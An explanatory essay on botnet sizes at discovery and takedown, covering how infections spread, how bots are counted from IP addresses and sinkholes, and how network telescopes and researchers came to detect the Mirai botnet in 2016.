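# Botnet sizes at discovery and takedown as evidence on detection thresholds

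## What a botnet is and when one counts as discovered

A botnet is a network of computers or other internet-connected devices running software that lets an operator control them remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The word is short for "robot network", and each machine is a bot. The operator usually leaves orders on a command server for the bots to fetch, rather than contacting each bot individually. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) lists the usual orders: send spam, steal passwords, fake clicks on advertisements, relay other people's traffic, or flood a website with requests until it fails (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack).

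Early botnets often received commands over a public chat system and were easy to shut down once defenders found the command server. Operators have since moved to ordinary web traffic, encryption and peer-to-peer designs, in which bots pass commands to one another. All three changes make a bot harder to tell from a normal machine.

A botnet is useful to its operator largely because it is big. *Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2022) treats scale as the distinguishing feature of botnets and notes that a single network may hold millions of machines. But each extra bot also gives outsiders another chance to notice something odd, so the sizes of botnets at discovery should be evidence of how large a network can get unseen. Those sizes are hard to compare because botnets grow in very different ways and "discovery" can mean several different events.

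### How machines join

The first way a botnet gains members is through a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how a worm finds a machine with a known flaw, sends its code across, and uses the flaw to start that code running. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software, compromised about 360,000 machines this way. A worm produces a botnet when its copies start accepting commands, but many early worms did nothing except spread.

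Mirai, the botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers behind several record-sized DDoS attacks in 2016, almost meets the strict definition of a worm. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) calls it "worm-like". Each bot probed random internet addresses and tried to log in with default passwords. When a login worked, the bot sent the address and password to a report server, and a separate program called a loader then installed the malware. The bots therefore found new victims but did not copy themselves. Mirai still counts as a worm here because no person had to act at any step and more bots found more victims.

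Malicious email is the second route, and Emotet is the standard example. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet infected computers mainly through spam with harmful attachments or links, written to look as if it came from someone the recipient knew. Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation, describes the delivery as fully automated, but a person still had to open the document. Once inside an organisation, Emotet guessed passwords and wrote itself to shared drives, according to *Emotet Malware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It could therefore spread by itself within an office network but relied on human mistakes to get from one office to the next.

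Other operators get people to install the software themselves. The 911 S5 network was a residential proxy service, which sold access to home internet connections so that customers' traffic seemed to come from an ordinary household. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, prosecutors allege that its administrator spread the malware through VPN programs, which people install to make their connections private, and by bundling it with pirated software. He allegedly ran the network from about 150 servers.

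The fourth route requires even less of the victim, because the device is already a bot when the victim buys it. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* describes BadBox 2.0, a botnet of TV streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and similar products. Some were infected before purchase, and others were infected by required apps, usually downloaded during set-up. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the total at more than 10 million devices.

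Only worms are self-spreading in the strict sense, which excludes 911 S5, BadBox 2.0 and most of Emotet's growth. How a botnet spreads affects how visible it is. Some worms scan for victims by trying address after address, which Weaver and colleagues call "highly anomalous behavior" that network devices can readily detect. They also describe worms that wait for victims to make contact, which produce no unusual traffic while finding targets. A TV box with malware installed at the factory is recruited without any network traffic. The two networks here with millions of members both grew without scanning, which may help explain their size, although the number of cheap TV boxes on sale must also have contributed.

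### Five events that pass for discovery

The possible discovery dates for a botnet can be weeks apart, as they are for Mirai. Early on 1 August 2016, a single address at a US hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes after it stopped, the botnet itself appeared, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute and 64,500 infected within 20 hours. Public reports of Mirai began on 31 August, and it made headlines in mid-September, when it had a steady population of between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

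Merit, a US network operator, recorded Mirai's first scan on 1 August, but researchers could identify it only after Mirai's author posted the source code on a hacker forum at the end of September. Merit runs a network telescope, a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic it stores. Since no real machine uses those addresses, nearly everything that arrives is scanning, error or the side effect of an attack. Researchers who read the code found that in every Mirai probe, a number that is normally random matched the address the probe was sent to. They then searched the stored traffic for that match and traced Mirai's start to the 1 August scan.

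Other records give different start dates for Mirai. Ullrich (2017), in *The Mirai Botnet*, looked for a password typical of Mirai and found one stray scan in February 2016, well before the botnet existed, then daily scans from 9 August. He calls the start "a bit hard to nail down". Antonakakis and colleagues used records from DNS, the system that machines use to look up the address behind a name. They found that lookups for one later Mirai network began on 1 August, almost three months before anyone captured a sample of its malware. But their DNS records also begin on 1 August, so the lookups may have started earlier.

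It helps to keep five events separate. First infection is when the first machine joins the botnet. The first trace is the earliest sign of the botnet in anyone's records, whether or not anyone understood it at the time. Recognition is when someone outside the operation realizes that the traces belong to one botnet. A public report may follow hours or months later. Takedown is a deliberate action that cuts the operator off from the bots by seizing servers, redirecting the bots' traffic or removing the malware.

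Here is an invented botnet of home routers, with the number of machines active on each date.

| Date | Event | Active bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First infection: the operator takes over one router | 1 |
| 4 March | First trace: a telescope stores some odd probes that nobody examines | 60 |
| 12 April | Recognition: an analyst ties a captured sample to the probes and to a command server | 9,000 |
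| 2 May | Public report: the analyst's firm publishes its findings | 30,000 |
| 20 September | Takedown: police seize the command servers | 45,000 |

Sixty, 9,000, 30,000 and 45,000 are all defensible figures for the size of this botnet at discovery. A press release in September might give a fifth, say 400,000, if the police added up every internet address that had ever contacted the servers. That total would be much higher because one machine can appear under many addresses over a summer.

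The 9,000 is the relevant figure for a question about visibility. The first trace shows what a sensor could record, which is a much lower bar than someone understanding it. Size at takedown depends heavily on courts, warrants and cooperation between countries. Kepner and colleagues say the process usually takes months to years, because defenders have to identify the victims and the bots, analyse the malware, clean machines and seize domain names. The gap was longer for 911 S5. The indictment covers activity from 2014 to July 2022, and the arrest came in May 2024. A takedown also doesn't always end the problem. According to the FBI, investigators identified the original BadBox in 2023 and disrupted it in 2024, and its successor then grew to millions of devices.

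Unfortunately, recognition is also the event that people are least likely to date in print, so the date of the public report usually has to be used instead. If a botnet is growing during that interval, its size on the day of the report is an upper limit on its size at recognition, and may be much larger (in the invented case, more than three times as large).

### Who is in a position to notice

Telescope operators can pick up a scanning botnet when it is still tiny. Merit's telescope covered 4.7 million addresses during the Mirai outbreak, or roughly one in 900 of all IPv4 addresses. A bot sending five random probes a second, the slowest rate that Antonakakis and colleagues counted as a scan, would hit it about every three minutes. But the telescope was also receiving 1.1 million background packets a minute from 269,000 addresses, and a few new scanners do not stand out in that traffic unless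 someone knows what to look for. This method also cannot detect botnets that never scan.

Antivirus firms collect malware from customers' computers and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to be infected. A captured sample can reveal the names of the command servers, but not how many other machines are running the same code. The firms also keep records that become meaningful only later. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a search of one such archive for attacks that exploited software flaws before the flaws were disclosed. The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of them in attacks nobody had known about, and some of the attacks had gone unnoticed for as long as two and a half years. These attacks did not necessarily involve botnets, but a botnet can likewise leave traces in a firm's records before anyone recognizes it.

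Internet providers carry the bots' traffic and can tie an address to a customer. Livingood and colleagues suggest that providers watch for connections to known command servers, lookups of suspicious domain names and complaints from outside. Providers can also get a list of infected machines from a sinkhole, a server that defenders run and redirect bots to. Much of this depends on someone having already identified the botnet, but detection may be possible without that. In traffic data with disguised addresses, Kepner and colleagues found regular spikes in which 75 machines, a very small number by the standards of this field, contacted the same 10. They consider this pattern characteristic of command traffic, but it is only a first trace, and someone would have to follow it up before it counted as recognition.

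Victims notice a botnet when its operator uses it against them. Google logged 158,800 addresses in a one-minute Mirai attack on 25 September 2016, which revealed a large part of the network. If the operator had only rented out the bots as relays, Google would have seen no flood to log. Advertising companies can similarly notice a botnet through fraudulent clicks, and Google credits its own researchers and two security firms, HUMAN Security and Trend Micro, with uncovering BadBox 2.0.

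Police tend to learn of a crime first and find the botnet behind it later. The FBI's Emotet investigation began when a small school system in North Carolina asked for help. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators turned their attention to the 911 S5 network while looking into purchases made with stolen credit cards at an online store for the U.S. military. Police can get into the operator's own servers, which outsiders mostly cannot do. That is how they counted about 1.6 million computers apparently infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021. Access to the servers reveals much more of a botnet than a network telescope does, but police usually get it near the end of the botnet's life.

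### A threshold as a probability

There is probably no fixed size, such as 10,000 machines, below which botnets are invisible and above which somebody finds them, because the many observers each see different evidence and rely partly on luck. One botnet may happen to infect a researcher's decoy on its first day, while another may run for years on devices that nobody inspects.

A better definition treats detection as a matter of odds. The detection threshold is the size at which a botnet of a given kind has a stated probability, such as one half, of having been recognised. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each bot independently has a chance $p$ of producing the piece of evidence that leads to recognition. The chance that a botnet of $N$ machines has been recognised is then

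$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance of discovery is about 10% for 1,000 bots, 50% for 7,000 and 90% for 23,000. Even at 30,000 bots, about one network in twenty would still be unknown. A threshold of 7,000 in this sense is therefore compatible with finding one botnet at 1,000 machines and missing another at 30,000, though either case would contradict a fixed cut-off at 7,000.

The formula treats each bot's chance of being detected as independent, but bots in one network run the same code, so one captured sample can expose all of them and one good disguise can hide them all. That makes both early and very late discoveries more common than the formula suggests. The formula also omits time, although a botnet that stays at 7,000 machines for a year gives observers far more opportunities to detect it than one that passes through that size in an afternoon. The definition has to specify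 the kind of botnet because $p$ could easily be many times larger for a scanning worm than for a TV box that quietly relays traffic.

The known cases would reveal such a threshold if, within one kind of botnet, the sizes at recognition clustered tightly enough to locate the curve relating size to the probability of recognition. But that probability also depends on how many botnets of each size went unrecognised, and the record doesn't include them.

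## How botnets are counted and why the figures disagree

Even recorded botnets are hard to compare because their published sizes measure different things. In *My Botnet Is Bigger Than Yours*, Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) blamed the contradictory figures of their day on the poorly defined term "botnet size" and proposed two measures. A botnet's footprint is the number of distinct machines infected over a stated period, which may be its whole life. Its live population is the number of bots active at one time.

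Suppose a botnet always has 10,000 bots online, but each day it loses 1,000 to repairs and infects 1,000 new machines. After 100 days its live population is still 10,000, but its footprint is 110,000.

Both numbers matter for detection. The live population determines how much scanning or attack traffic the botnet can produce at one time. Abu Rajab and colleagues treat it as the measure of what an operator can do with one command. The footprint is probably a better guide to whether someone has captured the malware, since an antivirus program could have found it on any machine the botnet ever infected.

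A botnet's footprint, the total number of machines it has infected, can be far larger than its live population, the number connected at one time. Over 300 days, Abu Rajab and colleagues used decoy machines to collect malware, extracted the details of the chat channels where bots received their orders, and sent in programs that posed as bots. They tracked 472 channels and could see the members of about half of the botnets. The largest footprints exceeded 450,000 when the researchers counted bots' names and came to around 100,000 when they counted addresses, but live populations were normally a few thousand. The researchers attributed the low live numbers to the limited capacity of the chat servers and the speed at which bots came and went.

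### Counting addresses

Researchers most often count IP addresses, because every connection carries one. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 papers that estimated botnet sizes. Eleven relied entirely on the number of distinct addresses seen within a fixed period, most commonly a day.

Internet providers usually lend a customer an address and later replace it with another from their pool. This address churn makes one infected machine look like several in a count of addresses. Telefónica in Spain reportedly replaced about 90% of its addresses every 24 hours, so a single infected computer there could add about 30 addresses to a month's total.

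Address sharing makes counts based on IP addresses too low. A home router uses network address translation (NAT) to let every device in the house share one public address, and some providers put many households behind one address. Three infected cameras in one house would therefore count as a single bot. In four weeks of data on Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet of home devices, Böck and colleagues found signs of at least two bots operating at once behind 9.5% of the addresses.

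The two errors need not cancel out. Address churn inflates the count more the longer it runs, while address sharing lowers it from the first hour. A count taken over months is therefore usually too high, and a one-hour count may well be too low.

Researchers usually limit the effect of churn by counting over a short period, when few machines have time to change address. Antonakakis and colleagues' telescope received Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, but they warned that such a total is a poor measure of size. They instead counted the addresses scanning at the start of each hour, dropping any that had been quiet for 20 minutes, and found a peak of about 600,000.

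An hourly count misses machines that are switched off at the time. It is never daytime everywhere at once, so no single hour captures all of a worldwide botnet. Combining the hourly counts would include the missing machines but would also reintroduce the churn.

### What Torpig's identifiers revealed

To measure the error in address counts, researchers need a botnet whose machines they can tell apart in some other way. Computers infected with Torpig, a Windows program that stole bank logins and credit card numbers, formed such a botnet. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009) describes how Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues took control of it for ten days.

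Torpig bots found their command server by calculating a list of domain names from the date and trying each name in turn. The researchers worked out the calculation, noticed that the operators had not registered many of the names for the coming weeks, and bought some themselves. From 25 January 2009 the bots reported to the researchers' sinkhole. The sinkhole had to answer in Torpig's own format, since bots that received no valid reply would have moved on to names the operators still held. The operators ended the experiment on 4 February by sending out a new version of Torpig with a different calculation.

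Each Torpig bot sent an identifier, usually derived from the model and serial number of its hard disk. The researchers saw 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, reports under the same identifier differed in details such as the operating system, which suggested that more than one machine was using it. Adding those details to the identifier raised the count to 182,914. The researchers then removed 114 apparent investigators, who were either running Torpig in virtual machines or sending requests that no real bot would send, leaving 182,800 bots.

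The same server logged 1,247,642 addresses, almost seven for every bot. More than three-quarters of the bots appeared in the first 48 hours, and new ones then became scarce, but new addresses kept arriving at an average of 4,690 an hour. Counting only addresses would have suggested that the botnet grew steadily for ten days. Torpig did infect about 49,000 new machines in that period, but most of the new addresses belonged to bots the server had already seen.

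In an average hour, the number of Torpig bots was only 1.3% below the number of IP addresses. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, this was because each bot reported every 20 minutes, more often than providers changed its address. Over a day the difference was 36.5%. Torpig's live population averaged about 49,000, roughly a quarter of its ten-day footprint. An hourly address count is a good measure of live population if bots check in frequently, but it would work badly for a botnet whose bots contacted their server twice a day.

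The error also varied greatly by country. Among the ten countries with the most infections, the number of addresses per bot ranged from 1.75 in the Netherlands to 13.35 in Germany, with 2.90 in the United States. Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many bots. One machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Bots also commonly shared addresses. About 79% were behind a router, proxy or similar device, and in one group 9,336 bots shared 2,753 addresses.

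### When sinkholes and identifiers mislead

Torpig was unusually easy to count because each bot's identifier normally lasted as long as the infection. Bots in chat-controlled botnets identified themselves by nicknames, and many generated a new one each time the computer started. This helps explain why the 2007 study found more names than addresses, the reverse of the Torpig result. Operators also ordered bots to clone themselves by opening extra connections under new names. Twenty of the botnets in that study, with a combined footprint of about 130,000 bots, created almost 2.4 million clones.

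An identifier helps in counting bots only if it lasts longer than the bot's address. Hajime bots choose a new identifier when they restart. Böck and colleagues could not use these identifiers to check their own estimates because the identifiers sometimes changed more often than the bots' addresses.

Sinkholes record only machines that try to connect, and they attract researchers and search-engine crawlers as well as bots. Most also lack anything like Torpig's identifier. A sinkhole that the security firm FireEye set up for the Mega-D botnet recorded 487,430 addresses in about five days. According to eWeek, FireEye's Todd Rosenberry cautioned that it was difficult to estimate the botnet's size from that number.

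A sinkhole can also show far fewer addresses than machines. Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011), in *Botnets*, a survey for the European Union's network security agency ENISA, give the example of Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment. Symantec monitored traffic to its command servers for ten weeks in 2010 and told machines apart by combining details such as computer name, operating system, and internal and external address. It identified about 100,000 infected machines behind just over 40,000 public addresses. Stuxnet probably had many victims inside company networks, where dozens of computers can share one public address.

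### Lookups, crawls and seized servers

Researchers can look for a botnet without seeing any of its members. A bot usually gets its command server's address by querying a nearby DNS server, which stores the answer for a while. In DNS cache snooping, a researcher queries that DNS server for the same name but instructs it not to consult any other server. If the server has the address stored, at least one of its users must have looked up the name recently, but the result is the same whether one machine did or ten thousand.

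Abu Rajab and colleagues used cache snooping, which involves probing DNS caches, for the botnets that hid their members, but said that turning the results into numbers of machines needed further work. *Peeking Through the Cloud* presents a way to do this. Plohmann and colleagues conclude that cache snooping gives a rough idea of how widely the malware has spread but no reliable figure for size. Some DNS servers refuse the restricted query used for cache snooping. An ordinary query works on them but leaves a stored answer behind, so two teams studying the same botnet can mistake answers left by each other's queries for signs of infected machines.

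Another approach uses the addresses that operators publish themselves. Some operators hide their real servers behind a rotating selection of bots, whose addresses they list in DNS. Repeated lookups produce a list of live bots, but the list can be very incomplete. Plohmann and colleagues cite a study of Storm, a large spam botnet, in which only about 1% of the active bots appeared on the list.

Peer-to-peer botnets such as Storm allow a more direct count. Each bot keeps a list of other bots, so a researcher can write a program that uses the botnet's protocol to request one bot's list, then the lists of every bot on it, and so on until no new bots appear. This crawl can miss bots behind routers that block incoming connections. Crawls of Storm could also overcount, because they picked up other investigators and ordinary users of the existing file-sharing network on which Storm ran. One team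 saw about 5,000 new members join within two hours that did not behave like real Storm bots and were probably created by researchers.

Plohmann and colleagues consider that the operator's own records, taken from a seized command server, may offer the most complete and accurate data of any method, including a history of the botnet. This depends on what the operator chose to log. The records also need the same care over definitions. For example, the 1.6 million computers that police counted on Emotet's servers were a footprint over about nine months, and the figure does not show how many were active on a given day.

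### Estimating machines from addresses

For most botnets, researchers have only IP addresses to count. Böck and colleagues therefore designed CARDCount, which corrects an address count using data on how long customers keep their addresses. It treats each provider's network separately because providers differ widely in how long they assign an address. In 2018 Deutsche Telekom assigned two-thirds of its addresses for 24 hours, while Bell Canada followed no obvious schedule.

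Take a network where every customer gets a new address after $d$ days, and a count that lasts $T$ days. An address can appear in the count if the customer received it at any time from $d$ days before the start until the end, a span of $d+T$ days. On average, such an address is in use for $dT/(d+T)$ days of the count. A machine that stays online throughout needs enough addresses to cover all $T$ days, which comes to $(d+T)/d$ of them. If the count contains $A$ addresses, the estimated number of machines is

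$$A\cdot\frac{d}{d+T}$$

If addresses change daily and the count lasts one week, the fraction is one eighth, so 8,000 addresses would correspond to 1,000 machines. Each machine accounts for eight addresses rather than seven because the week usually starts and ends partway through an address's 24 hours. Real customers keep their addresses for varying lengths of time, so CARDCount averages the fraction over a sample of those times for each network, then adds up the networks' estimates.

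The samples came from RIPE Atlas, a collection of small measuring devices that volunteers connect to their home networks. Each device has a permanent identifier, so Böck and colleagues could also use them to test CARDCount against a known total. Over 28 days, counting addresses gave 5.12 times the true number of devices, while CARDCount gave 0.91 times. An older method was closer, at 0.97 times. It takes the largest number of addresses active at the same time in each network and adds these numbers together.

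Atlas devices are almost always on, which suits the older method, but bots come and go. To imitate this, the researchers gave each device a 30% chance of being seen in any hour. Over the longest period tested, the older method then found about half of the devices, while CARDCount's estimate was 89% of the true number.

They went on to apply both methods to 28 days of data from Hajime and from Mirai's descendants in 2018.

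| Botnet | Addresses | CARDCount estimate | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime | 33,496 | 7,269 | 3,521 |
| Mirai | 37,389 | 8,654 | 2,673 |

Böck and colleagues report that CARDCount is 51.6% more accurate for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. Those percentages are actually the differences between the two estimates, divided by CARDCount's estimate. The true number of machines is unknown, so the case for preferring CARDCount rests on the Atlas simulation. That case is fairly good, but the method is hard to apply widely because Atlas had enough data only for networks containing 1.5% of the Hajime addresses and 3.9% of the Mirai ones.

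CARDCount also undercounts short infections. If seven different machines each join a botnet for one day of a week and use one address apiece, the formula counts them as roughly one machine that kept changing address. Like other address-based methods, it cannot determine how many bots share an address. Böck and colleagues therefore regard its results as closer to a lower bound than an exact count.

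### Headline figures

In a companion document to their survey, Plohmann and colleagues complain that most published botnet sizes are extrapolated from a small sample of addresses, and that many are published without a method or a time period. They also see a strong incentive to exaggerate, since a bigger threat brings more media attention and makes it easier to raise money. The widely reported figures they cite include 13 million bots for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab. Giles Hogben, who edited the survey, said in ENISA's *Facing the cyber-zombies* that such numbers determine hundreds of millions of euros of security investment.

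None of this proves that anyone knowingly inflated a particular figure, and Plohmann and colleagues accept that address sharing can cause serious undercounting. But when several totals are defensible, a firm that wants publicity can exaggerate without counting dishonestly by announcing the largest.

Some organisations show how uncertain their counts are. The Conficker Working Group, which ran sinkholes for the Windows worm of that name, said the real number of infections was between 25% and 75% of the figure it displayed. That implied 1 to 3 million machines when Plohmann and colleagues were writing. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, published three totals side by side, counting addresses active in the last 5, 10 or 30 days. Readers could at least see how much the total depended on the period chosen.

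Dividing an address count by a standard number does not give a reliable machine count, because the ratio of addresses to machines varies among the botnets for which both figures exist. One of these is Kimwolf, a more recent botnet made up largely of Android TV boxes.

| Botnet | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig | 1.25 million in ten days | 182,800 in the same ten days | 6.8 |
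| Mirai | 55.4 million in seven months | about 600,000 at its peak | 92 |
| Kimwolf | about 12 million in a week | about 2 million | 6 |
| Stuxnet | just over 40,000 in ten weeks | about 100,000 in the same ten weeks | 0.4 |

Mirai's ratio of 92 is so high partly because it compares the addresses seen over seven months with the 600,000 devices active at the peak. Many devices that passed through the botnet in that time were not active at the peak. The ratio is therefore not a measure of address churn, and dividing another botnet's address total by it would not give a meaningful estimate of its size.

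Even when both counts cover the same period, the ratio of addresses to machines depends on how long that period is. In the Hajime data, dividing the address count by the CARDCount estimate gives 1.1 addresses per machine for one day, 1.9 for a week and 4.6 for four weeks. The ratio also varies between botnets, and Kimwolf's for a week is about three times Hajime's. The providers involved, the amount of address sharing and the turnover of bots all affect it, and press releases rarely include enough detail to correct for them.

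A sinkhole could record 1 million IP addresses in ten days from botnets of very different sizes. If the bots were spread among internet providers as Torpig's German victims were, there would be about 75,000 machines. At the ratio of addresses to machines for Torpig's Dutch victims, there would be about 570,000. If the bots were concentrated in offices, as Stuxnet's may have been, there could be more than a million.

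Totals counted over a long period are most likely to be too high for botnets on home connections, which is a reason not to treat the 19 million IP addresses associated with 911 S5 as 19 million computers. Where only a long-running total survives, the botnet may have been a tenth of that size or less when somebody first recognised it, and smaller still if it grew between then and the count.

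## Detection through scanning: Mirai and earlier worms

A worm that picks its targets at random cannot avoid network telescopes, because an unused address looks like any other until a probe goes unanswered. How soon a telescope receives a probe from a bot depends on how fast the bot probes and how much of the scanned address space the telescope covers.

Suppose the telescope holds a share $f$ of the addresses that the worm scans. Each probe misses it with probability $1-f$, so the chance of at least one hit after $n$ probes is

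$$1-(1-f)^n$$

On average, a bot sends $1/f$ probes for every one that lands in the telescope.

Mirai's code contained a list of 340.2 million addresses to skip, which left about 3.95 billion. Merit's telescope covered 4.7 million addresses, about 0.12% of the rest, or one in 841. At the slow pace of five probes a second, a bot would hit the telescope every 168 seconds on average. Its chance of at least one hit would be 30% after one minute, 83% after five minutes and 97% after ten. Ullrich estimates that Mirai skipped about 20% of the internet rather than 8%, which would shorten the average wait to 146 seconds.

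Many bots probably did scan about that slowly. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most sent less than 250 bytes a second, or about six probes at the minimum size of 40 bytes. They considered this an underestimate, since a bot may have stopped scanning while it tried passwords or carried out commands. But an infected device that Ullrich tested scanned about 200 addresses a second, enough to hit Merit's telescope every four seconds.

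Smaller sensors take much longer to receive a probe. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) describes about 500 decoy servers that imitated vulnerable devices. At the other extreme, the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) ran a telescope covering one in every 256 internet addresses in 2011. The table shows the average time before sensors of different sizes would receive a probe from bots that scan Mirai's address space at five probes a second.

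| Sensor | Addresses | Wait with one bot | Wait with 1,000 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small office network | 256 | 36 days | 51 minutes |
| Decoy servers | 500 | 18 days | 26 minutes |
| Merit's telescope | 4.7 million | 168 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| UCSD's telescope | 16.8 million | 47 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

A thousand slow bots would therefore reach even a small office within about an hour. The decoys partly make up for their small number by replying to the bots. A telescope never replies, so it records only the opening packet of each attempt and misses the login and the malware. MalwareTech's decoys exchanged messages with each connecting device and recorded its address only after it sent a command specific to Mirai. This method leaves little doubt that the device is a Mirai bot, but it requires someone to know the command beforehand.

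### Mirai's first day

The first trace of Mirai is a two-hour scan that its operator ran on 1 August 2016, before the botnet had any bots. The scan presumably produced a list of vulnerable devices, which the loader then infected almost all at once. This would explain why 834 devices began scanning in the first minute and why Mirai had infected 11,000 within ten minutes. Mirai spent almost no time as a botnet of ten or a hundred machines.

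The count of 834 bots may well be too low. The telescope could count a bot only after receiving a probe from it, and at five probes a second only 30% of bots would have reached the telescope within a minute. If all the bots scanned that slowly, about 2,800 were already active, but the true number was closer to 834 if they scanned faster.

Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai's initial doubling time as about 75 minutes, which can describe only part of the first day. At that rate, Mirai would have grown more than 60,000-fold in 20 hours. It grew from 834 to 11,000 bots in about nine minutes, doubling every two and a half minutes, then took most of the next 20 hours to reach 64,500, doubling roughly every eight hours.

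The researchers suggest that Mirai grew more slowly than some earlier worms because the infected devices had little computing power or bandwidth, guessing passwords rarely worked, and the loader may not have kept up with the victims that the bots reported.

### Why the early probes went unnoticed

At five probes a second each, the first 834 bots would have sent Merit's telescope about 300 packets a minute. The telescope received an average of 1.1 million packets a minute, about 0.78 million of them not from Mirai, so the first bots would have added about 0.04% to the background. At the speed of Ullrich's test device, they would have added 1.5%, which ordinary variation in the traffic could probably still hide.

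Mirai would have been much easier to detect by looking only at Telnet traffic, because its early probes targeted Telnet, an old service for logging in to a device remotely. Mirai soon generated as much Telnet scanning as all other sources combined. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, dates this to the second day. He credits the observation to the research team's honeypots, but the honeypots in the published study began recording only in November, so the figure probably comes from the telescope.

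A simple graph of Telnet probes would have shown the traffic doubling within a day or two, when Mirai had infected roughly 65,000 devices. That is a fair estimate of the size at which Mirai was obvious to anyone monitoring Telnet on a large network telescope. A more careful observer might have noticed it earlier, but the graph alone would not have shown whether the new traffic came from one botnet, several botnets or a poorly run research project.

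The daily scans that Ullrich found from August onwards were a much weaker signal. Their number stayed low until about 21 September, then rose sharply. He considers that the best date for the outbreak, but by then the botnet was seven weeks old and close to its September maximum. He was searching for a single password, and the version of Mirai that its author later published tried ten username and password pairs on each potential victim, chosen at random from a list of 62. If every pair was equally likely, a given pair came up in only about one attack in six.

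Mirai's probes contained the target's address where a packet normally has a random number. Researchers later used this fingerprint to identify the probes, and it was far more powerful than either method. Merit Network thinks Mirai's author probably chose this design for efficiency. The number is 32 bits long, so about one in 4.3 billion ordinary packets would match by chance. The telescope's records of 370 billion packets should therefore have contained about 86 accidental matches, but Antonakakis and colleagues found 116.2 billion matching packets. In the records from before Mirai appeared, they found only three addresses that had sent matching scans, one of which belonged to a security company.

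This test can identify a probable Mirai bot from a single packet, and the telescope could have flagged the operator's own scan on 1 August. The researchers needed the published source code to find the pattern, although in principle someone could have spotted it in the stored packets during the two months before the code's release.

The researchers also used the fingerprint to check how much of the botnet the telescope had seen. They compared the addresses it had recorded with those used in two September attacks on the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. About 96% of the addresses that Google logged in one attack had also scanned the telescope, and the share was the same for a smaller sample from the other. Address churn may have inflated the overlap, since a Mirai bot could have been assigned an address that an unrelated attacker had used earlier. Still, the overlap fits the formula's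 prediction that very few active bots go unseen by a large telescope for long.

### How people recognised Mirai

The first people to identify Mirai did so from the malware itself. *Linux/Mirai, how old ELF malcode is recycled* (2016), by the volunteer malware research group MalwareMustDie, describes system administrators sending in samples from 4 August, three days after the outbreak began. Many of the files were broken. Mirai deleted its program file once it was running, so investigators often had to copy the program from the device's memory. Few antivirus products detected Mirai, which the group blamed on the shortage of samples.

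The group published its analysis on 31 August, but a test-run log in the post includes a clock reading that corresponds to 27 August. If the clock was right, an outsider was analyzing Mirai at least four days before the public report. The researchers probably recognized what they had in the last week of August, though they could have done so somewhat earlier.

The Russian antivirus company Doctor Web (2016) had also been tracking the malware. It catalogued an earlier version, Linux.DDoS.87, in May and found a new one, Linux.DDoS.89, at the beginning of August. The Telnet scanner first appeared in the August version, so telescopes could not have detected the May version. Doctor Web therefore knew of the malware before it became a worm, but did not publish this history until 27 September.

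The number of bots on 31 August is uncertain because Antonakakis and colleagues plot the population over time but state no figure for that date. Since the botnet grew rapidly in mid-September, a reasonable guess for the end of August is between 65,000, the first-day figure, and 200,000, the September plateau. Ullrich's low counts make the lower end more likely. The population could also have fallen below 65,000 after the first day, because rebooting a device removed the infection.

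The report on 31 August attracted little attention, according to Bursztein, though some of the trade press covered it. On 5 September, Paganini (2016) noted in *Linux/Mirai ELF, when malware is recycled could be still dangerous* that many antivirus programs still missed the malware. Mirai became widely known only when its operators used it against prominent targets. Attacks on OVH, a large French hosting company, began on 18 September, and OVH counted 145,000 devices taking part. Three days later, an attack on Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second, about 35 times the average of the 269 attacks the site had suffered since 2012.

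Mirai is therefore a poor example of telescopes giving early warning. Nobody published an explanation for four weeks, apparently mainly because too few people were examining the data and there were too few working samples to compare it with.

### A peak shared by rivals

Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices at the end of November, but no single operator controlled them all, because other people had started their own versions after the source code became public. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped the command servers by shared domain names and addresses and found 33 clusters with no infrastructure in common. Some clusters may have had the same operator, since several attacked the same targets.

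To compare the clusters, the researchers counted how often customers of one large US internet provider looked up each cluster's domain names. The busiest cluster peaked at 61,440 lookups in a day. It was behind an October attack on Dyn, a DNS company, which made Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites hard to reach. The original botnet peaked at 58,335 and a third network at 36,378. These figures count lookups rather than bots and come from one provider, so they indicate relative size at best. They do suggest that the largest operator controlled far fewer than all 600,000 bots.

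Mirai killed competing malware on each device it infected, including other versions of Mirai, and blocked the services a competitor could use to get in. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* describes dozens of variants competing for vulnerable devices. The November peak came after one variant began exploiting a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. The variant was faulty and knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them. The company soon supplied a fix, and by late February 2017 the total population had fallen to about 100,000.

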